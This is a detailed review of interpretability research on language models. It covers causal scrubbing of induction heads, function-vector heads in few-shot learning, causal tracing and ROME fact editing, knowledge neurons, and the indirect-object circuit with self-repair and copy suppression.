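The Redwood researchers applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Two heads in layer 1 behaved like induction heads, and one in layer 0 mostly attended to the previous token. The test data were web texts cut off after tokens where induction tends to help, whether or not it gave the right answer in that text.

The intact model's loss on these texts was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different, randomly chosen text as input. The heads therefore accounted for a difference of 0.053, which served as the scale for every later test.

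The standard account implies that the values and queries come only from the token embeddings, and the keys only from the previous-token head. The researchers first tested each restriction separately, leaving the other two inputs intact. For the keys, the previous-token head received the real text only at the preceding position and took its attention weights from another text. Restricting the values kept 90% of the 0.053, restricting the keys kept 79%, and restricting the queries kept only 51%. With all three restrictions, the model recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

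The researchers then looked for what the account had left out.

| Hypothesis | Queries (%) | Keys (%) | Values (%) | All together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. Adds the average effect of the layer-0 heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Queries and keys use three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Leaves four layer-0 heads unscrubbed | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

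Many heads in layer 0 attend strongly to the position they are writing to, so they alter each token's representation in a regular way before layer 1 reads it. An induction head probably learns to use the altered version. The first refinement allowed for this, while still taking all the layer-0 attention weights from another text, and raised the total to 62%.

The second refinement allowed longer matches. In "Mrs. Dursley", the tokens "D" and "urs" both repeat earlier text, so a head that matches both has stronger evidence for "ley" than one that matches only "urs". Letting queries and keys draw on the current token and the two before it brought the total to 76%.

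Some heads in layer 0 also attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention therefore varies with the text, so replacing it with attention from another text misrepresents them. The third hypothesis avoided this by leaving these heads and the previous-token head unchanged. It recovered 91% but explained much less about what these heads do. In the extreme, a hypothesis that every part of the model matters in some unspecified way recovers 100%, because it permits no replacements.

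The fourth refinement therefore accepted a lower score in order to test a more specific claim. A layer-0 head's input contains only token embeddings, so the head copies the same information from an earlier "Democratic" as from the current one. The researchers treated three such heads as if they attended only to the current token, and resampled the rest of their real output. They also scrubbed the previous-token head again, and the resulting score was 86%. A further version allowed for the previous-token head's odd behaviour around quotation marks, full stops and a few common words, which raised the score to 89%.

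The researchers called the standard account "quite incorrect" for these heads. That is a fair description of the claim that the three paths are the whole mechanism, but the steps themselves were still part of it. The previous-token head alone supplied most of what the keys needed, and every refinement kept the matching and copying while adding more inputs to them. Some of those who wrote the induction-heads paper may have expected the standard account to be incomplete, since their guesses of its score, made before they heard the result, were roughly right.

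### What the percentage can hide

A false hypothesis can get a high score, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Suppose a model receives two random bits and should output 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Instead, it always outputs the first bit, so it is wrong on half of the inputs. A researcher proposes that it outputs the second bit. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same second bit. The first bit is now random, so the output is random too and is still wrong half the time. The average loss is unchanged, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

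Comparing losses input by input would expose this error. On the input 00, the intact model is always right, but the scrubbed model is right only half the time. This kind of cancellation can happen only when the intact model makes mistakes, because a wrong hypothesis cannot do better than a perfect model on any input.

Redwood Research pointed out other ways for a wrong hypothesis to pass. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't distinguish between rival hypotheses about which one a component detects. If some components suppress a behaviour, a hypothesis that omits them may score well because scrubbing has disabled the suppression.

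The method also requires a lot of computation, because each path from the input to the output gets its own sampled input. In the worst case, the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Some tests are impossible because the dataset contains no second text with the required property. For example, few web pages have a given first name at three specified positions and a given surname after each.

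The second test case was a three-layer transformer that the Redwood researchers had trained to judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. Their first hypothesis was that two heads check whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses, and a third checks their order. This hypothesis scored 88%, which gave no obvious sign that anything was wrong. But the two heads also reacted to strings such as ")(()", which have equal counts but begin with a closing parenthesis. Adding this behavior to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%.

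A more detailed hypothesis, which also described where the heads get their information, recovered 72%. The intact model's loss was 0.0003, the scrubbed model's was 1.22, and the baseline, which paired the model's outputs with shuffled labels, had a loss of 4.30. About 26% of the strings were balanced. Predicting a 26% chance of "balanced" for every string would give a loss of about 0.57, less than half the scrubbed model's, and would "recover" 87% on the same scale.

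The baseline is high because the model is extremely confident, and confident wrong answers add a lot to the loss. This also makes the loss a harsh measure of the hypothesis. The scrubbed model still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so it had kept some relevant information. The researchers later agreed that they should have reported the comparison with a constant guess. They expected the scrubbed model to beat the constant guess if its confidence were adjusted, but reported no result. The 72% can't be compared with the 35% for induction, because the baseline there was the same model with only its induction heads disrupted.

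A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." An explanation that scored 95% could reasonably be called basically correct, but Shlegeris thought explanations with scores this low might be either good enough for AI safety work or too incomplete to be useful for it.

In a later review, Shlegeris said the method's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, including mediocre results for the indirect-object circuit, and that these results had led Redwood to stop working in the field. He suggested that few others adopted causal scrubbing partly because it made their explanations look bad. A reply cited cases where explanations had held up, including one of a small network trained on modular arithmetic.

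Nanda, a co-author of the induction-heads paper, welcomed the method but worried that it "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". Whether it does depends on the claim being tested. The 35% figure counts against the claim that the three steps are a complete description, but not against the narrower claim that a previous-token head feeds an induction head, which can be true even if many other heads also feed the induction head.

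### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

Causal scrubbing tested how induction heads work, but not the claim that they account for most in-context learning. The rival to that claim came from research on few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model answers "Cairo". It can't copy the answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

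A function vector is a compact representation of such a task. To build one, researchers average the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for the same task, then add the averages together. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task with no examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the most important of these heads in GPT-J, an open language model, attend to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. Only some of them passed the usual test for induction heads, which is to show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

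Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how strongly the head attended to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the example answers in few-shot prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts and measured how much the score of the right answer rose.

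The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. In seven models they did not overlap at all, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores may therefore also remove some of the mechanism behind function vectors.

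To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each type while sparing the top 2% of the other, a method they call ablation with exclusion. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads. They tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks, each with ten examples in the prompt. None of these tasks had been used to identify the function-vector heads.

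Without exclusion, ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. This agrees with a 2024 result by Crosbie and Shutova, which *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) cites as evidence that induction heads are important for in-context tasks. With exclusion, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads did in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads still caused a large drop, and the gap between the effects of ablating function-vector heads and induction heads widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

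Olsson and colleagues' measure gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two effects shrank as models grew. The two groups meant different things by "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues had acknowledged both meanings and chosen the loss difference because it was more general, noting that it correlated with performance on few-shot tasks on average. Yin and Steinhardt consider this choice the main reason for the disagreement. Their results therefore narrow the broader claim about in-context learning but leave the finding about token loss intact.

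Exclusion doesn't separate the two mechanisms completely. It spares only the top 2% of heads on the other score, while a typical function-vector head is at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Many of the heads ablated for their function-vector scores may therefore also have done some induction. Many of the ablated induction heads may likewise have contributed to the function-vector mechanism, which makes the small effect of removing them more informative.

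In the Pythia models, which have public training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had first scored highly for induction, and no heads changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, but their observations don't show that a model needs this step.

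### Training without the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, they ignored the loss on any token that had already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. Induction can predict these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the data. By the end of training, the altered model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the standard model's.

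As a control, they trained a third model, ignoring the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, close to the standard model's 93.7%, while the altered model reached only 13.3%. The drop in copying accuracy therefore came from which tokens they ignored, not from the smaller amount of training.

The altered model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks that require generating an answer rather than copying it, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the standard model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appeared in the prompt by chance. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the standard one 15.1%, which suggests that the standard model had been getting some answers by copying. Yet the altered model's loss difference between early and late tokens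 seemed to worsen over training, so that measure evidently reflects copying more than the ability to pick up a new task.

These results weaken the stepping-stone idea but do not rule it out. The altered model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, and the main comparison used one training run per condition. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that in-context learning gets worse when the formation of induction heads is suppressed during training, and improves when it is encouraged. But the paper measures in-context learning by comparing the loss on late tokens with the loss on early ones, so its result is compatible with those of Şahin and colleagues.

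### Replies in 2026

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion on three models of a 3-billion-parameter design: a standard transformer, a model they had "grown" from four layers to 36 by duplicating layers during training, and a "looped" model that applies one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more.

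The relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads varied between models, though. When Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the standard one on both measures. With 9% of heads removed, the harm from losing function-vector heads levelled off after the early part of a text, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting late tokens in the grown and looped models, but never in the standard one. How much a model relies on induction heads thus depends on how it was built as well as on its size.

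*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) questions whether the two mechanisms are rivals. It builds on a report that the heads producing function vectors largely overlap with "symbolic induction heads" (a correlation of 0.82), which apply induction to abstract patterns instead of particular tokens. The tests used two such patterns, ABA and ABB, in Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google. Adding a pattern's function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Adding random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy to 0.5%.

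If the function vector carries what symbolic induction heads normally compute, a model given the vector should work without those heads. Ablating seven of them left accuracy at 89% on ABB, as predicted, but accuracy fell to 65% on ABA, so the vector only partly replaced them there. Ablating nine heads that read out the answer reduced accuracy to 29% on ABB and 13% on ABA, because the model could no longer use the vector's information.

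This is close to the fuzzy matching that Olsson and colleagues had in mind in 2022. But they identified induction heads by how well the heads copy random tokens, and a head that works only on abstract patterns could fail that test. Their hypothesis may have been partly right about the operation and wrong about which heads perform it. So far, the evidence for this comes from two patterns in one small model, and only one pattern fits cleanly.

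## Where a language model stores facts, from 2022

When a model completes "Egypt:" with "Cairo", it must get the fact from its parameters. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed that GPT-style models store such facts in their middle MLP layers and retrieve them while processing the last token of the subject's name. They first located facts by patching activations, then rewrote facts by changing the weights in those layers. The successful edits seemed to strongly confirm the locations, but other researchers later found that the two results did not reliably agree for individual facts.

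### Causal tracing

For causal tracing, a form of denoising, Meng and colleagues ran the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL three times on each prompt. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, they saved all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually made the model lose the answer. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.
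3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but reset one activation, at one token and layer, to its clean value.

The activation's indirect effect is the probability it recovers:

IE = P(answer | noise, activation restored) − P(answer | noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt recovered much of the loss, as expected, since the model's prediction is computed from that position. Meng and colleagues also found a new site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When they restored only MLP outputs, over several adjacent layers at a time, the effect at this site peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

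They also restored the residual stream at an early layer while keeping the later MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. The restoration then lost its effect, so the MLP layers seemed to turn the subject's name into information about the subject. They hypothesised that each middle MLP layer adds some memorised properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well.

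### The rank-one edit

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues treated part of an MLP layer as a lookup table. The layer's neurons produce a vector k, the key, and a matrix W converts it into the output v = Wk, the value. If the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that leads to "Seattle", then changing W so that the same key retrieves a new value v* should move the Space Needle to Paris. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces W with

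Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

where k* is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random openings. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from the keys that Wikipedia text produces, keeps the change small for other keys. Gradient descent finds v* by searching for an MLP output that makes the whole model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.

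ROME worked well on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts that Meng and colleagues built to test such edits. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one for all the edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was still more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, close to the 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found its effect. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

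But the search for v* only requires a vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris" as the model's final output. Such a vector could exist even if the edited layer never stored "Seattle". The closest rival hypothesis is that the middle MLP layers are a convenient place to write a new fact, wherever the model stores the old one. Averages over many facts can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict a peak in the middle layers.

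### Does tracing predict where edits work?

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, and editing overwrites the stored fact, then edits should work best at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. This can be tested because the effect peaks at different layers for different facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, gets right. For many of these facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that existing methods edited, and for some it peaked as late as layers 16 to 20.

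They edited each fact at nine different layers. The rewrite score S was the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The tracing effect T was the share of the lost probability that restoring the MLP outputs around that layer recovered. They then fitted the regression

S = α_ℓ + β_ℓT

in which each layer ℓ has its own intercept and slope. If tracing predicts editing, adding T should explain much more of the variation in S than the layer alone does. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between S and T was slightly negative (−0.13).

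ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the last layer's failure, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored edits by paraphrases or by similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a different dataset.

They also changed the editing problem to give tracing a better chance. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

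| Editing problem | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer from the corrupted run likely |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" likely |

They combined these with four editing methods: ROME, a version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The choice of layer alone now explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more variance for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

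Fact forcing with fine-tuning showed the clearest positive relation, with tracing adding a small but statistically significant gain of about 3 points. Fact forcing resembles causal tracing most closely, since both start from a noised subject and try to recover the right answer. The noise seems to explain this relation, because amplification has the same target without the noise and showed no comparable relation. Even for fact forcing, a researcher would do better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

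Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Alternatively, an edit may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The result also fits one part of the original hypothesis, Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. If that is true, edits should succeed at many layers, but a successful edit at one layer can't show that the layer held the original fact.

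### Knowledge neurons

A stronger claim about location had come a year before causal tracing. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few MLP neurons express each fact. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored each neuron by

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is x, and P′ is its derivative. They kept high-scoring neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact, and found 4.13 per fact on average. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared only 0.09.

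Setting the neurons linked to a fact to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. For neurons chosen only because they were highly active, setting them to zero lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because Dai and colleagues chose the neurons largely by the effect that they then measured. The integral above equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone. They did not choose the comparison neurons this way. They also adjusted the selection threshold until the average number of neurons was between two and five, so the small number partly results from the method. Better evidence came from web text, where the neurons were much more active in passages that contained both the subject and the answer (0.485)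 than in passages with only the subject (0.019).

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the method found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". By the study's measures, grammatical number was about as localised as facts, and in the same top layers. Suppressing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to predict plural words such as "these" and "several", but also "scattered", which isn't plural but often accompanies plural nouns.

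Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The grammar result shows that the method isn't specific to facts, but it doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere. The small effect on the model's answers is stronger evidence against the claim that these neurons store facts. Suppressing the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

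They also criticised ROME. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged the first problem, noting that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately. Such failures are evidence against the claim that ROME changes what the model *knows* about Canada, but a fact stored in one direction could still be in a middle MLP layer.

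Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption that all wordings of a fact share the same neurons. They identified each fact's neurons with three methods and measured how many recurred in more than one wording. In Llama 3 8B, all three methods put the same 77% of facts below the threshold for consistency. Erasing the neurons found for one wording of an inconsistent fact rarely erased the fact in its other wordings, with a score of 0.04 out of 1. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score to 0.40, but also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The 77% depends on the threshold chosen, but the erasure results also suggest that many of these neurons are tied more to a particular wording than to the fact.

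### Can an edit show where something is?

Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing by arguing that it identifies which activations carry the information during a run, whereas editing depends on where a change of weights would best alter the answer. This is a good defence of tracing, but accepting it means giving up the argument that ROME's successful edits confirmed the tracing results.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make a similar case with truthfulness instead of facts. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then added a fixed vector to each head's output, which made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch found that the same edit at 16 random heads did much worse. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones,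 and both came close to fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Five of 24 single heads drawn at random were as effective. A claim about location can therefore pass a matched control with a crude edit but fail it with a better one. ROME also optimises its edit when it searches for v*.

If tracing is the only evidence, the way it corrupts the prompt matters. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment on 145 pairs of facts, but instead of adding noise they replaced one subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The clear MLP peak near layer 16, which was two to five times as high with noise, largely disappeared. They suspect that noise pushes the activations outside their normal range, but they don't claim that the original peak was an illusion. Part of the difference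 may also arise because noise hides even the fact that the subject is a landmark, while a swap keeps everything the two landmarks have in common.

The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer without any patching. Meng and colleagues, however, had found their results robust to different noise settings. The peak shows that restoring these activations helps the model recover the answer despite the noise, but its height is a poor measure of how much of a fact the layer stores.

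### What remains of the claim

The original hypothesis specified a token position, a type of component and a range of layers, and the position has held up best. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same site at the last subject token in two newer GPT-style models and in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Editing also worked best at that token in both diffusion models.

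The role of the MLP layers is less certain. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 100 facts in each of several models. GPT and Llama models showed the expected MLP effect, but early attention layers had larger effects in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Restoring these attention outputs helped a great deal, but holding them at their corrupted values while restoring the residual stream did little harm. Choe and colleagues favor the first result because setting the attention outputs to zero also pointed to attention. Park and Jo, who used a larger Qwen model, found that the MLP site was still the main one and attention was secondary.

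The evidence is weakest for storage in a particular layer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's representation through a few chosen layers and gave the other layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the other layers to process Merkel. Across 2,000 facts per model, the smallest set averaged about five layers in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Qwen3 8B, and the layers were often not consecutive. For about 80% of facts, they found a second set that also worked.

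Hochman and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that specific MLP layers store facts. It is weaker evidence against Meng and colleagues, who had already proposed that information accumulates over several layers. The search replaced whole layers, so it can't separate the effects of MLP and attention, and it is unclear whether a model ever uses the second set in a normal run. The results fit with tracing's failure to predict editing success. If recalling a fact takes several steps, changing any necessary step could change the answer, whether or not that step retrieves the fact.

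A small case study of GPT-2 XL also suggests that ROME writes facts differently from how the model learned them. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, converted the residual stream at each layer into a prediction. In the unedited model, the first sign that Elon Musk was born in South Africa appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the country to Germany, "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24. They also found that the layer causal tracing identified for the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is was 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording.

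The remaining claim concerns a stage of processing in which the early and middle layers of many models, mainly their MLPs, add information about a subject at the last token of its name. The claim that causal tracing identifies the layer to edit has not survived, though *Moir* (2026), a new editing method, still uses tracing to choose its layers. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) shows that choosing layers this way can reduce editing accuracy. On a set of edits to biographies in GPT-2 XL, the layer chosen by tracing gave a rewrite accuracy of 0.689, compared with 0.826 for the best single layer for the whole set and 0.890 for the best layer for each fact.

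## The indirect-object circuit and the choice of ablation, from 2022

Whereas causal tracing pointed to one site in a model, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain how a language model performs one small task from input to output. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject.

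Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

### Twenty-six heads and three steps

They proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
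3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the logits with path patching. They replaced a head's output along one path with its output on a prompt where the task has no answer because all three names are different. If this noticeably changed the logit difference, they added the head to the circuit and looked for the heads that fed into it.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
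|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to a name and raise its logit |
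| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are gone |

The evidence for the later heads' roles was stronger. To test the name movers, Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate what each would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

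For the S-inhibition heads, they patched in outputs from prompts that changed either where the repeated name first stood or which name it was. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31P + 0.99T

where P is +1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and T is +1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. The heads therefore mostly pass on the position of the repeated name, a signal that later researchers also looked for with DAS. Reversing both kinds of information gave a logit difference of −3.16, so the model preferred "John".

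They then tested the whole circuit against three criteria. For faithfulness, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using averages from three-name prompts with the same template. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a drop of 0.46. This percentage is a simple ratio of the two logit differences, whereas Mueller and colleagues later subtracted a fully ablated baseline.

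The second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit C and the model M to behave alike even after both lose the same set of heads K:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

where F is the average logit difference. The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. The third criterion, minimality, asks whether each head makes a difference once some others are gone. Every head did, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

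A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, which made it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. All these tests left the MLP layers intact. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task by themselves.

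### Heads that take over

Removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, but other heads had changed their behaviour to compensate, so the small drop does not show that the name movers are unimportant. Wang and colleagues picked the eight strongest of these other heads as backup name movers. Four closely resembled the originals, two copied both names equally, and two mainly tracked the subject.

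They suspected that this came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for the effect, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can change as a result. On 1,209 factual prompts, ablating an attention layer in the middle of the model caused changes in later layers that restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers, which normally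 lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They defined

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

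Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes the logits. A useful head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor changes from S to S′ and nothing else responds,

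change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect was 0.5. The logit then falls by only 0.21, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Some apparent backup behaviour is therefore a side effect of normalisation, not of another head taking over. The choice of ablation also matters. For one head in the last layer of a small model, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

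### Copy suppression

The circuit's negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, L10H7, on a reproduction of GPT-2's training data and found that it suppresses copying in many kinds of text, as it does in this circuit.

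After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared before, so L10H7 lowers that logit too. "Mary" is the right answer in this case, but the suppression is too weak to change the model's choice.

To measure how much of the head's work this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, D_kept, with the change from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect, D_ablated:

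effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_ablated

The account explains 76.9% of the head's effect. It doesn't predict exactly how strongly the head will act in a given context, but it covers far more text than the 15 templates. The original measurements are still valid, and the behavior they recorded is one instance of a more general function.

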